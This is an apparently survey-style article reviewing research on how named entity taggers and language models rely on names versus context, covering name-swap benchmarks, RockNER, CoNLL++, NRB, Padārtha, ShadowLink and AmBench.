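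China and the United States each have two lists of names. The "difficult" American list has Native American and African American names, and names that are also place names or ordinary words, such as Madison and Brown. The table gives F1 for persons only, averaged over the 20 names, and BERT's recall.

| Names in the test set | LSTM with GloVe vectors | BERT | BERT's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
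| United States, common | 98.2 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| India | 98.0 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| Taiwan | 93.9 | 94.8 | 92.0 |
| Nigeria | 94.1 | 93.8 | 90.2 |
| United States, difficult | 90.2 | 92.3 | 88.5 |
| Indonesia | 88.7 | 92.0 | 85.8 |
| Vietnam | 84.2 | 89.8 | 84.2 |

Common American names raise the scores above the original ones, so swapping names doesn't in itself make the sentences harder to label. Because the contexts are the same in every row, the names account for BERT's 9.3-point gap between common American and Vietnamese names. BERT's precision stays close to 98% throughout, so it rarely mistakes other words for people's names. Its main error is missing names, which is worse for software that has to remove them from documents. The NER step in *Prεεmpt* (2025), a system that disguises personal details in a prompt before a language model receives it, missed unusual names such as "Co-tan".

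Scores varied widely between names from the same country, which the averages do not show. The LSTM scored 37.9 with the Vietnamese name "My On" and 62.5 with "Thien Thai". "My On" consists of two English words, and the BERT model in this experiment converts all text to lower case, so it could not use the capital letters to recognize the name. The results therefore partly reflect which names look like ordinary English.

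(The article's text says that BERT does worst on names from Ethiopia, Nigeria and the Philippines. By its own table, BERT does worse on Vietnamese names. What sets those three countries apart is that the older LSTM taggers beat BERT on them.)

The names of places and organisations are harder to swap. "We withdrew money from the Bank of America" makes no sense if a newspaper replaces the bank, so Agarwal and colleagues sorted the organisations by hand into banks, newspapers, sports teams and so on, and swapped only within each group. When they replaced the names of people, places and organisations with Indian ones, BERT's F1 over all types fell from 94.4 to 91.5. With Vietnamese names it fell to 88.2. The LSTM's F1 fell from 91.2 to 80.7 with Indian names and to 73.6 with Vietnamese ones. Replacing only personal names with Indian ones had not lowered the scores, so the places and organisations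 probably caused most of the drop with Indian names.

One of the LSTM's new errors was to tag "Hari Bhoomi" as a person, even though the sentence called it "the Italian newspaper Hari Bhoomi". The mismatch between "Italian" and a Hindi name may not be the cause, because the same tagger correctly labelled an Indian name after "German". The published examples all come from this older tagger, so they don't show whether BERT made the same mistakes.

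### Names with no pattern at all

A Vietnamese name still looks like a name to many readers. In *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020) replaced names with random strings of words, which don't look like names. They used ACE2005, a dataset whose annotators also mark descriptions and pronouns that refer to an entity. This matters because "he" and "Putin" occur in much the same contexts, so a tagger that had to mark one but not the other would struggle to tell them apart once the names were replaced with random strings.

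Lin and colleagues trained a separate BERT tagger on each version of the benchmark. In what they call name permutation, each name always becomes the same random string, so "Putin" becomes "the united" throughout the training and test sets. The tagger can still memorise these strings, but it can't guess the entity type of a new string from its form. In mention permutation, every occurrence gets its own string, so "Putin" is "the united" in one sentence and "which girl" in the next. The tagger can then use only the context.

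| Version of the text | F1, all types | Persons | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.76 | 86.31 | 74.70 |
| Name permutation | 62.28 | 73.41 | 33.33 |
| Mention permutation | 51.58 | 61.78 | 9.38 |

With nothing but context, the tagger keeps 63% of its original score. The loss is much greater for weapons than for persons.

The form of names matters most for names the tagger hasn't seen before. In the original text, recall is 89.1% for mentions that also occur in the training set and 79.1% for new ones. After name permutation, recall falls to 76.3% and 46.7%. A tagger normally recognizes a new street because its name ends in "Street", but a random string contains no such clue.

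Lin and colleagues also conclude that repeated names make a tagger worse at using context. They base this on recall for unseen mentions, which is higher after mention permutation (54.0%) than after name permutation (46.7%), even though name permutation leaves the tagger more to learn from. But the two figures seem to cover different mentions. After mention permutation, almost every mention in the test set is unseen, and the precision and recall reported for unseen mentions give an F1 of 51.6, almost the same as the score for the whole test set. After name permutation, only the mentions that were already new, about 42%, count as unseen. The other 58% include pronouns and frequent famous names, whose contexts may be easier. The conclusion could still be right, but this comparison doesn't establish it.

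In another experiment, they kept all the names but only a share of the training sentences. They copied these sentences and filled the copies with names of the right type from the full training set. For persons, organisations and political places such as countries, keeping more than 30% of the sentences hardly improved the score. The tagger apparently needs fewer examples to learn a benchmark's contexts than to learn its names.

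### When a reader couldn't tell either

Random swaps can leave a sentence from which nobody could infer a name's type. In "X spoke to Y on April 5", one of Lin and colleagues' examples with the names removed, X could be a person, a company or a government. Part of the fall from 81.76 to 51.58 is therefore due to missing information, which would lower even a perfect reader's score.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their sentences are ambiguous, but reply that real text is too. Someone who reads that "La La Land" is great has to know that it is a film. This ambiguity is a good reason to test taggers on unfamiliar names, but it also means that the experiment measures how much information names carry, rather than whether a tagger fails to use context that would have given it the answer.

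Swapping one real name for another causes a milder form of the problem. *Breaking BERT* (2021) replaces entities with others of the same type and acknowledges that the new sentences may not make sense. Even the careful replacements in *Entity-Switched Datasets* include "Priya Khemka had given Thungapuram the lead", which Agarwal and colleagues call hard. Neither they nor Lin and colleagues report how well people label the altered sentences. In the partial-input study, people often failed to infer the type of a hidden word, so a human score on the altered sentences might be well below 100.

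### Changing the context instead

*RockNER* is the most direct comparison because it changes the names and the context of the same test sentences, first separately and then together. The sentences come from OntoNotes, which is larger than CoNLL-2003 and has more entity types. To replace a name, the method looks it up in Wikidata, a public database, and picks another entity of the same narrow type, such as Bari for Beijing (both "big city"). For people, it randomly combines first, middle and last names. To change the context, it hides up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs and uses BERT to suggest substitutes. It takes suggestions ranked 100th to 200th so that the words fit the grammar but are unexpected.

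These are the F1 scores. RoBERTa is a version of BERT with more pre-training.

| Tagger | Original | Names changed | Context changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| BERT | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

Changing the names lowers scores far more than changing the contexts. RoBERTa loses 29.0 points from new names and 5.2 from new contexts. It loses 33.9 when both change, almost exactly the sum of the two, which suggests that the changes cause different errors. The error overlap confirms this, since only 4% of the entities that RoBERTa got wrong under either change were wrong under both.

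The size of the gap depends on how the test was built, though. *RockNER* keeps only new names that the taggers get wrong when given the name alone. A tagger that relies on names is bound to fail on these, so they are a good test of whether it can use context instead, but they exaggerate the harm that an ordinary set of new names would do. *RockNER* also selects altered contexts that lowered the LSTM's score. Even so, it replaces every name and at most three words of context, and the remaining words may be enough to show the type.

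OntoNotes separates countries, cities and states from other locations, such as mountains and rivers, and RoBERTa's largest increase in errors was confusion between these two types. CoNLL-2003 labels both as LOC, so this confusion would not count as an error there.

Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023), in *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, tried to cause more errors by selecting which context words to replace. In their example sentence, "rackets" is a better clue than "tournament" that Wilson is a sports equipment company. One of their methods uses BERT's gradients to find the words that interact most with the name. Gradients measure how much a small change in the input would alter the output. Other methods choose words by grammar, and one chooses at random. The replacement is either a dictionary synonym or a word predicted by RoBERTa.

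Changing five words in each sentence lowered BERT's F1 by 10% to 20%. Five words is a large share of a typical sentence in CoNLL's test set, where the average is fewer than 13 tokens, including the names. Even after this much change, the drop was smaller in percentage terms than the 31% to 52% drop for the taggers when *RockNER* changed the names, although the tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

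Random replacement was about as effective as the gradient method, though it changed the meaning of the sentences more. Replacing words with RoBERTa's guesses lowered performance much more than using synonyms, but a guess can also change the correct answer. In Chen and colleagues' own example, replacing "rackets" with "guidance" makes Wilson a person. Some of the measured drop may therefore come from counting sensible answers to the altered sentences as errors.

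Their attack worked less well on W-NUT17, a collection of short and messy texts. They suggest that a tagger can't rely on context much in such texts, so changing the context hurts its performance less.

### CoNLL taggers on the news of 2020

Artificial changes show what a tagger depends on, but not how much the world has changed since 1996. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) measured that with CoNLL++, a new test set of Reuters articles from 5–7 December 2020. Nearly all the articles in the original test set are from the same dates in 1996, and the two sets have almost the same number of tokens. The annotators also relabelled some of the old articles to check that they were following the original rules.

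Liu and Ritter trained more than 20 models on the 1996 training set and scored them on both test sets. An LSTM tagger with a CRF lost 20.3% of its F1 on the new articles, BERT-large lost 2.0%, and RoBERTa-large gained 0.6%. So some taggers with labeled training data from 1996 work as well on news from 2020 as on news from 1996.

A drop could mean that the old scores were inflated. Researchers had used the same test set for almost 20 years and kept the methods that did well on it, so some of their progress might have been luck with those particular articles. This is called adaptive overfitting, and Liu and Ritter looked for it in two ways:

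- They plotted the new scores against the old ones. If the gains on the old test set had been luck, each point gained there should bring less than a point on the new one. It brought about 2.7 points.
- They shuffled the 1996 articles into new training and test sets. A model that had been tuned to the old test articles should do worse on the new split, but most did slightly better.

They had enough computing power for only one shuffle, which may have produced an easy test set. The better models also tended to have more pre-training on more recent text, which would especially help them on the 2020 articles. But neither result gives any sign of inflation.

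Liu and Ritter blame the drop in scores on the age of the pre-training text. To test this, they retrained ELMo, an older pre-trained model built from LSTMs, on news from 2016–2019 instead of text that was mostly news from 2007–2011. The labelled examples from 1996 stayed the same. ELMo's score on CoNLL++ rose from 87.1 to 90.8, and its drop relative to the old test set shrank from 5.7% to 1.4%. They also made a version of RoBERTa for each year from 2007 to 2019 by further pre-training it on that year's news. Versions trained on later years tended to score higher on CoNLL++, with a correlation of 0.55.

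The ELMo experiment is strong evidence that the age of the text matters, but age can't be the whole explanation. Two LSTM taggers lost 20.3% and 6.5% even though their word vectors came from the same Wikipedia text. SciBERT's pre-training text runs up to 2019, but the model still lost 8.9%, presumably because that text is scientific papers and not news.

Good scores on recent news also don't show that a tagger has learned to use context. A model trained on news up to 2019 has already seen the names of many people and companies in the news of December 2020. *RockNER* finds that pre-training mainly improves robustness to changed names, possibly because the models have seen more names or because they are better at using context.

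### Rebalancing the training data

If taggers rely on names because doing so works on their training data, training them on different data should change how much they rely on names. In *Towards Building More Robust NER Datasets*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how informative each name and each context is, then changed the balance between the two in the data.

They fine-tuned one BERT classifier on names alone and another on sentences with the whole name masked. Another classifier gets no input and learns only how common each type is. For each example, the information in the name, in bits, is

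log₂ *p*(correct type | name) − log₂ *p*(correct type | no input)

and the formula for the context is the same. Suppose the classifier without input gives "person" a probability of 0.25. A name that raises this to 0.9 is worth log₂(0.9/0.25) ≈ 1.85 bits. A name that lowers it to 0.01 is worth about −4.6 bits, because it points to the wrong type. In one sentence from OntoNotes about a "Mr. Apple", the name scores −6.62 and the context, including "Mr.", scores 1.63.

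On average, names were more informative than contexts in all six datasets that Ma and colleagues examined. (*Padārtha* (2026), a benchmark for classical Sanskrit, shows the opposite.) But names and contexts are often about equally informative. Of the 23,499 names from CoNLL-2003, 78% are within half a bit of their contexts, 14% are clearly more informative and 8% are clearly less. This fits with the partial-input results, where BERT could usually predict the type of a hidden word when given that the word belonged to a name. It's also better evidence than those results, because this context-only classifier was trained on masked sentences and its input doesn't include the rest of the name.

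Training examples with equally informative names and contexts did little to teach a tagger to use context. Ma and colleagues trained a tagger on 1,000 random CoNLL examples, and it had an F1 of 64.3 on a test set with unseen names. Adding 1,000 of the equally informative examples left F1 at 64.1, while adding 1,000 with more informative contexts raised it to 68.0. The pattern is less clear on ACE2005, where the equally informative examples helped a little.

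They then rebuilt the full training sets. One method adds copies of sentences with informative contexts and puts difficult names in the copies. Another replaces uninformative contexts with informative ones. The table shows BERT's F1 on CoNLL-2003 after each method replaced 40% of the names or contexts.

| Training set | Ordinary test set | Unseen names | Ambiguous names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.2 | 70.9 | 44.5 |
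| Difficult names in informative contexts | 90.6 | 77.1 | 48.9 |
| Uninformative contexts replaced | 89.7 | 78.4 | 55.7 |

The same model does considerably better on the harder tests, so its reliance on names is not fixed and comes partly from the data. It scores up to 1.5 points lower on the ordinary test set, so a developer who looks only at that score would never choose the altered data. Its score of 55.7 on ambiguous names is still poor. Ma and colleagues used only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and say that their conclusions may not hold for large language models.

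### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Recent work finds the same weakness in newer models, with some exceptions. *FLUKE* (2025) makes many kinds of small changes to test sentences and evaluates both large language models and fine-tuned models on them. For NER, changing the geographical origin of names was the most revealing test, and every model did better on names from some places than from others. Almost all the models, though not BERT, also relied heavily on capital letters.

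In a master's thesis, *Evaluating Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition through Robustness Testing*, Mathews (2025) compared BERT taggers trained on CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes. A case-sensitive tagger trained on CoNLL still recognised people well when their names came from different regions. Errors were common with names that are also ordinary words, such as "Mark" and "Will". Names like "My On" may therefore be a more persistent problem than foreign names in general.

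Outside NER, *MemoReason* (2026) changed the names in documents without changing the answers to questions about those documents. The accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, fell from 58.3% to 54.5%. The larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had no clear loss from new names, but lost 4.5 points when the numbers and dates changed. No one seems to have repeated *RockNER*'s comparison between names and context with the strongest current models yet.

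### Telling the causes apart

A lower score on new data can have at least three causes, which call for different remedies.

A tagger that has memorised names scores lower when the same sentences contain different names, as with the Vietnamese names substituted into CoNLL. Pre-training on more recent text may hide this problem for a few years, until many new people appear in the news. Training on examples that put difficult names in informative contexts addresses it more directly.

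When context cues such as the honorifics in MUC-6 are missing, a model's score can drop even if every name is familiar. Swapping names wouldn't reveal a reliance on honorifics, because the honorifics would still be there. A longer list of names wouldn't fix that reliance either.

A new kind of text changes both the names and the cues, along with spelling, capitalization and sometimes the annotation rules. All of these may contribute when a tagger trained on CoNLL does badly on Wikipedia. Mathews found that taggers trained on OntoNotes, which covers several genres, did better on unfamiliar kinds of text than those trained only on CoNLL's news. Liu and Ritter largely avoided changing the kind of text by keeping to the same news agency and annotation rules. Their new test set has fewer tables of sports results, but they report that leaving the tables out didn't affect the scores.

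They didn't separate the other two causes, and suggest that future work examine whether the names or the language changed. A simple experiment with their test sets would be to swap the names between the 1996 and 2020 articles. If the older taggers then recovered on the 2020 articles and got worse on the 1996 ones, the names would be the cause. If the scores hardly moved, the surrounding words would be the cause.

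## Ambiguous names whose context settles the type

The sentence "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture" is about a Japanese city. A reader who has never heard of the city can tell from "is located in" that Obama is a place. A tagger that labels "Obama" as a person here is using the name as a shortcut.

In *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues collected 5,275 sentences of this kind. They called the set NRB, after "name regularity bias", the tendency to type a name by the name itself and ignore the context. Their other examples include Gonzales, "a small city in Ascension Parish", a woman called Madrid who "won her first campaign in 1978", and a man called Asda who "joined his brother". These are real sentences from Wikipedia whose wording settles the type, unlike sentences with randomly swapped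 names.

### Building the test set

Ghaddar and colleagues started with Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles whose subjects share a name. The page for "Bromwich" links to the town of West Bromwich, the town's football club and the rugby league player Kenny Bromwich. The researchers looked up each article's subject in Freebase, a public database, and kept the people, locations and organisations. They assumed that "Bromwich" means the player throughout his article, as in a sentence where Bromwich "made his NRL debut for the Melbourne Storm".

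Two programs decided which sentences to keep:

- A standard tagger from Stanford had to get the name wrong with a confidence above 0.85. It labelled Bromwich as an organisation with a confidence of 0.97.
- A context-only tagger had to get it right, with a probability at least 0.25 higher than for the next type. It gave 0.58 to person and 0.30 to organisation, a margin of 0.28.

The researchers built their own context-only tagger. They ran the Stanford tagger over all of Wikipedia and replaced every name it found with the name's type, so that "Baghdad is the capital of Iraq" would become "LOC is the capital of LOC". They then trained a 5-gram language model on this text. The model estimates the probability of each word from the four words before it. To tag a name, the program replaces it with each type in turn and compares the probabilities of the resulting sentences. For the sentence about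 Fukui, the rescaled probabilities are 0.61 for location, 0.28 for organisation and 0.11 for person.

Such a simple model can use only a few words on either side of the name. If it gets the type right by a clear margin, the evidence must be close to the name and worded in a familiar way. These sentences therefore don't require long chains of reasoning or background from a whole article, so such demands can't explain why a tagger fails on them.

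The set contains only capitalized one-word names, so finding the name is easy and nearly all the difficulty is in choosing its type. A person checked the sentences and removed 1.3% of them because the label was wrong or the nearby words didn't settle the type. This largely meets Geirhos and colleagues' demand for a well-defined intended solution. However, approving a label is easier than supplying one, so people who tagged the sentences from scratch would probably get more than 1.3% of them wrong.

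### The same names in easy sentences

A low score on these sentences could mean only that a tagger trained on news does poorly on Wikipedia text. Ghaddar and colleagues therefore made a control set of 5,192 Wikipedia sentences with the same names, such as "Obama" for the president. They included a sentence only if the Stanford tagger was right with a confidence above 0.85 and the context-only tagger was right by a margin of less than 0.1. In the control sentences, then, the name suggests the correct type and the context adds little.

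The table gives F1 scores for taggers trained on CoNLL-2003. The first three feed vectors from a pre-trained model into a new LSTM, while the last two are fine-tuned pre-trained models.

| Tagger | CoNLL test set | Control set | Ambiguous names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair-LSTM | 93.0 | 99.6 | 27.6 |
| ELMo-LSTM | 92.5 | 98.2 | 31.7 |
| BERT-LSTM | 91.9 | 98.1 | 38.3 |
| BERT-base | 92.2 | 98.7 | 75.5 |
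| BERT-large | 92.9 | 98.5 | 75.6 |

Of the five taggers, Flair-LSTM scores highest on the usual test and lowest on the ambiguous names. The taggers' scores span only 1.1 points on the usual test but 48 on the ambiguous names.

The control scores rule out some other explanations for the errors, because they show that the taggers can handle these names in Wikipedia sentences when the names have their usual type. The taggers also find the boundaries of the ambiguous names more than 99% of the time, so almost all their errors are wrong types.

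The control set is less useful for checking whether the taggers can use Wikipedia's contexts, because a tagger can ignore the context there and still do well. Phrases like "is located in far southwestern" are typical of an encyclopedia and probably rare in Reuters stories, so a tagger trained on CoNLL might ignore them because it never learned what they indicate. Ghaddar and colleagues point out that BERT's pre-training text included Wikipedia while ELMo's did not, which may be why BERT-LSTM beats ELMo-LSTM on the ambiguous names despite a lower score on the usual test.

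### Why fine-tuned BERT does better

BERT-large does no better than the smaller BERT-base on the ambiguous names. Training on OntoNotes, which is four times as large as CoNLL, doesn't help BERT either; BERT-large trained on it scores 75.4. Ghaddar and colleagues go too far when they infer from this that the bias is neither a data issue nor a matter of model capacity. A version of BERT-base cut down to four layers scored only 52%, so size matters at the lower end. The mix of examples can also matter, as Ma and colleagues showed by rebalancing their training sets, even if adding more of the same doesn't help.

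The researchers attribute BERT's advantage to its pre-training. Filling in hidden words takes the same skill as working out an ambiguous name's type from its context. Fine-tuning makes only a few passes over the data and changes the network in small steps, so the network may keep much of this skill. They used SpanBERT, a variant that learns to predict several hidden words in a row, which may suit the task especially well.

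They tested several alternatives. Giving ELMo-LSTM more layers and units made it worse. Shallower versions of BERT still scored far above the LSTMs, so depth alone doesn't explain the gap. They also replaced BERT's pre-trained weights with random ones, except in the layer that holds its word vectors, and fine-tuned it as before. Its score on the ambiguous names fell to the level of the LSTM taggers, and its scores on the standard benchmarks fell by 12–15%.

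This last experiment is good evidence that pre-training matters, but it doesn't show that hidden words are the reason, because it removes everything that BERT's upper layers learned. A fairer test would compare BERT with a similar network trained to predict the next word, using the same text and fine-tuning.

BERT-LSTM also complicates the explanation. Its vectors come from a network with the same pre-training in predicting hidden words, yet it scores half as high as fine-tuned BERT. The new LSTM, which is trained only on CoNLL, may pick out the information about the name because that is usually enough there. If so, pre-training can make the contextual evidence available without ensuring that a tagger uses it.

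### Three ways to weaken the name

Ghaddar and colleagues then tried to make taggers use the context more, without training them on NRB examples. One method is the masking described earlier, which adds copies of training sentences with the name hidden. Another freezes the lower half of BERT's layers, including its word vectors, so that fine-tuning can't overwrite what those layers learned in pre-training.

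The most effective single method adds noise to names during training. Suppose the sentence contains "New York", which is a location:

1. With probability 0.8, the program picks a wrong type at random, such as person.
2. It adds a "location to person" vector to the vectors for "New" and "York". There is one such vector for each pair of true and wrong types, so *K* types require *K*(*K* − 1) of them.
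3. An extra output layer tries to predict the wrong type, "person". Training adjusts the noise vectors and this layer to make that prediction succeed.
4. The tagger itself still has to predict "location", and training adjusts its own weights for that purpose.

The noise makes "New York" resemble a person's name, while the rest of the sentence still indicates a place. The program draws new wrong types on every pass through the data. Like masking, the method applies only to names with three ordinary words before or after them, which give the model context to learn from.

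The vector for "location to person" differs from the one for "organisation to person", so a network could get around the method by learning to recognise the vectors and working out the true type from them. The results suggest that this didn't happen much, since it would not have helped on new sentences without noise.

| BERT-large trained on CoNLL | CoNLL test set | Ambiguous names |
|---|---|---|
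| Ordinary training | 92.9 | 75.6 |
| With masking | 92.9 | 82.9 |
| With frozen lower layers | 92.7 | 83.1 |
| With noise | 92.7 | 86.1 |
| With all three | 92.8 | 89.7 |

Together, the methods remove more than half of the shortfall on ambiguous names. They work about as well with OntoNotes, raising the score from 75.4 to 88.8, although masking alone adds only 1.9 points there. They also raise BERT's score from 25.5 to 38.6 when the researchers randomly permute the names in CoNLL's test set, so the gain isn't limited to sentences that a 5-gram model selected.

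These gains also reduce the doubt about the control set, especially for BERT. It improved without any labelled examples from Wikipedia, so it must already have been able to use many of those contexts. The evidence is weaker for ELMo-LSTM, whose score rose only from 31.7 to 45.7 with masking and noise, so unfamiliar phrasing may explain part of its low score.

To see what had changed inside BERT-large, the researchers counted how many of the 16 attention heads in each layer gave their largest weight to the name. In the last two layers, almost all the heads did so in the ordinary version, and fewer did after the new training. This is consistent with the model relying more on context, but attention weights are an uncertain guide to how much a word influences the answer.

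The same methods helped in other languages, though less evenly. Ghaddar and colleagues translated both test sets into seven languages, translated them back, and discarded sentences that had changed too much, which removed between 19% and 53% of the ambiguous ones. The BERT taggers scored from 54.3 in Afrikaans to 72.3 in Spanish. Training with all three methods added between 3 points (Finnish) and 10 points (Afrikaans), but lowered scores on the ordinary test sets by up to 1.5 points. Translation may have weakened some of the clues that the English sentences were chosen for, so these results are hard to compare with the English ones.

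### What the usual test can't distinguish

None of the changes in BERT-large's score on the English test sets is statistically significant. The ordinary tagger and the best new one differ in fewer than 20 decisions on each set. CoNLL's test set has about 5,000 names, so that is less than about 0.4% of them, and the CoNLL score can't show that one of the taggers scores 14 points higher on ambiguous names.

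Because such names are scarce, Flair-LSTM's NRB score of 27.6 doesn't imply that it mislabels most ambiguous names in everyday text. The Stanford tagger found about 440,000 names that matched their disambiguation pages, and Ghaddar and colleagues set their thresholds to keep about 5,000 of the most difficult, or roughly 1.2%. If BERT-large mislabels a quarter of those, the errors amount to about 0.3% of the 440,000. This is only an indication of scale, because BERT-large would also mislabel some of the names left out.

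The selection also favors taggers whose faults differ from the Stanford tagger's, even if they make as many mistakes overall. Every sentence in NRB is one the Stanford tagger got wrong, so a tagger with exactly the same faults would score zero. Estimating the everyday error rate would require a random sample of ambiguous names, including the easy ones.

### Rare names and rare senses in Sanskrit

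*Padārtha*, a benchmark from August 2026, labels 108,335 mentions of names in the *Mahābhārata*, a Sanskrit epic, with 18 detailed types such as gods, sages, humans and mythical places. Its 5,000 test verses were chosen to include many rare names, and about half of the mentions in them have a form that never occurs in the training data.

Many names in the epic have more than one bearer. Aśvatthāman, for example, is both a warrior and an elephant, and in a famous episode the warrior's father hears that "Aśvatthāman" is dead and wrongly believes that he has lost his son. *Padārtha* singles out 1,227 test mentions whose correct type differs from the name's most frequent type.

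The table gives results for the 18 types. The first three models were fine-tuned on the epic. MuRIL is a BERT-like model for Indian languages. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial language model from Google, got only instructions and a few examples.

| Model | Recall, seen names (%) | Recall, unseen names (%) | Rare senses: right type (%) | Wrong type (%) | Name not found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL | 72.5 | 18.3 | 24.2 | 32.6 | 43.2 |
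| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.2 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 32.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 68.4 | 18.8 | 25.3 | 27.4 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.4 | 55.6 | 59.5 | 27.1 | 13.3 |

The fine-tuned models recall seen names more than three times as often as unseen ones. A name counts as unseen if its exact form is new. Sanskrit names change their endings, so some unseen names are probably familiar names in an unfamiliar form, and the models fail on them anyway.

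On the rare senses, the fine-tuned models choose a wrong type in 27.4% to 32.6% of cases. *Padārtha* interprets this as falling back on the name's usual type. That is plausible, but the published figures count all wrong types together. Since there are 18 types, some errors may be types other than the usual one, so the percentages are an upper limit on how often the models chose the usual type.

Gemini's share of wrong types is almost the same, but it finds far more of the names, so that share understates how well it resolves ambiguity. Of the rare-sense names each model found, Gemini typed about 69% correctly, compared with 43% for MuRIL, 48% for Gemma and 50% for Qwen. The paper acknowledges that this advantage may come partly from Gemini having read the epic or commentaries on it. Some of the errors may be debatable, since a second Sanskrit scholar agreed with the original annotator's detailed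 labels only 79.7% of the time.

The benchmark paper also reports Ma and colleagues' measure of information. On average across the 18 types, the context provides 1.19 bits and the name −0.31, so a classifier given only the name does worse than one given no input. The test set's many rare names probably explain part of the difference from English news. A classifier can't have learned much about a name it has never seen, and may be confidently wrong about one with a misleading form.

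### Famous and less famous bearers of a name

Even the correct type doesn't always settle what a name refers to. Michael Jordan the basketball player and Michael Jordan the scientist are both people. A version of name regularity bias also occurs in entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right entry in a database such as Wikipedia.

In *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*, Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021) say that an entity *e*₁ overshadows another entity *e*₂ if the two can share a name and *e*₁ is more common in some large body of text (P(*e*₁) > P(*e*₂)). They estimated how common an entity is from the number of Wikipedia pages that link to its article.

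Their dataset, ShadowLink, also starts from disambiguation pages, but its text comes from outside Wikipedia, mainly to avoid sentences that the systems had already seen. The researchers followed the references in each article to other websites, found sentences that mention the entity, and shortened its name to the ambiguous form, such as "Smith" for "John Smith". They then tested eight linking systems on 904 common entities, 904 overshadowed ones, and 904 rare entities whose names are mostly unambiguous. These are the F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the four systems that they analysed most closely:

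| System | Common entity | Overshadowed entity | Rare entity, mostly unshared name |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| WAT | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| GENRE | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| REL | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

AIDA scored 0.35 on overshadowed entities, the best result of all eight systems. These are obscure entities that share a name with a better-known one. GENRE and REL have trouble with them but do very well on rare entities with names of their own, so obscurity alone doesn't explain their errors.

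Two people who tried a sample of the task scored about 0.96 on overshadowed entities and 0.95 on common ones. This shows that an entity's fame needn't affect the answer, but the scores exaggerate the gap between people and systems. The people chose between two entities, while the systems could pick any entry. The human scores also leave out the 14 of 91 examples that at least one person found ambiguous. Shortening the names may have caused some of that ambiguity, because a writer who uses only "Smith" normally makes sure readers know which Smith it is.

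Provatorova and colleagues found each system's default answer by putting the names into sentences that give no useful evidence, such as "This reminded me of Smith today." If a system gives the same answer in a sentence that contains evidence, the context has probably had little effect. On overshadowed entities, about 65% of REL's wrong answers matched its default. The same calculation from the published error counts gives 67% for WAT, 59% for GENRE and 34% for AIDA. The researchers' statement that most errors come from such defaults is therefore true of three systems but not of AIDA, which did best.

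The default isn't always the most famous bearer of the name, either. On the common entities, REL gave its default answer in about 57% of cases, and more than 40% of those answers were wrong. Some systems evidently default to a meaning that neither fits the sentence nor has the most links on Wikipedia. ShadowLink is still used to test newer systems, including those in *Select, Don't Train* (2026), which use a large language model to pick the right entry from a list of candidates.

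## Large language models asked to find people's names

Software that removes personal data from a text has to find a name before it can hide it. Developers now use large language models for this, for example to remove patients' names from health records. If the model misses a name, the later steps can't protect the person.

In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on rare names that look like the names of things. They present their benchmark, AmBench, as a test of name regularity bias, which Ghaddar and colleagues had found in BERT and older taggers. Errors on AmBench are harder to interpret than errors on the earlier test, because AmBench's texts are meant to leave a name's type ambiguous, while Ghaddar and colleagues chose sentences that make it clear.

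### "Traces of Adomite"

In the article's main example, a speaker says, "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site", then adds that the culprit was probably there for a few days before leaving. Popular models classified "Adomite" as a substance, although no such substance exists and Adomite is a real surname.

Pham and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the mistake:

- The neighbouring words "traces of" may be more common before substances than before people.
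- The suffix "-ite" is common in the names of minerals.
- A mineral called adamite exists, and its name differs by one letter.

Only "traces of" is context, while the suffix "-ite" and the resemblance to "adamite" are features of the name itself. Either feature can influence a model without the other. A model could have learned that words ending in "-ite" usually name minerals without ever seeing "adamite", or it could treat "Adomite" as a misspelling of "adamite" without knowing anything about suffixes.

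Researchers could separate these cues by changing one at a time. "Traces of Williams" keeps the neighbouring words but removes the "-ite" ending and the resemblance to a particular mineral. "I had lunch with Adomite" keeps the name but changes the neighbouring words. A surname that ends in "-ite" but resembles no particular mineral would isolate the suffix. The article doesn't report these comparisons for Adomite, but the benchmark includes something close to the Williams test because its texts also contain common names.

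### How the benchmark works

Pham and colleagues collected names from five public sources, including a genealogy website with more than two million surnames. They searched for names that turn into the name of a thing when one letter is added, removed or changed. They then used Wikidata to discard any that were also the exact name of a thing. About 12,000 remained:

| Resembles a | Number of names | Examples |
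|---|---|---|
| Place | 2,061 | Canad, Danmark, Singapor |
| Organisation | 3,605 | Mercedees, Rewters, Versache |
| Syndrome | 5,245 | Erlers Danlos, Holte Oram |
| Mineral | 589 | Adomite, Bosite |
| Bacterium | 677 | Jonesi, Zebellia |

GPT-4o wrote two-sentence texts with a gap for the name, then checked whether each made sense with both a typical person's name and a typical name for a thing. Two people also rated the texts, and the researchers chose five for each kind of name from those both raters accepted. With five texts per name, the benchmark has about 60,000 test items.

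One text for place-like names contains the sentence "I have always relied on ___ for support" and then uses "she" for the person or place. The texts for organisation-like names mention a "manager". In one, the narrator writes "I recently got feedback from ___ on my proposal" and then describes the manager's reaction. The other texts refer to "the subject". In one of these, the narrator has read about ___ and adds that the subject can be deceptive.

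Each kind of name has its own five texts, so a difference between two kinds could come from the names or the texts. Some texts use "she", which is fairly good evidence of a person, and others use "the subject", which is hardly any evidence. The article doesn't test the mineral-like names in the texts with "she", which would show how much this matters.

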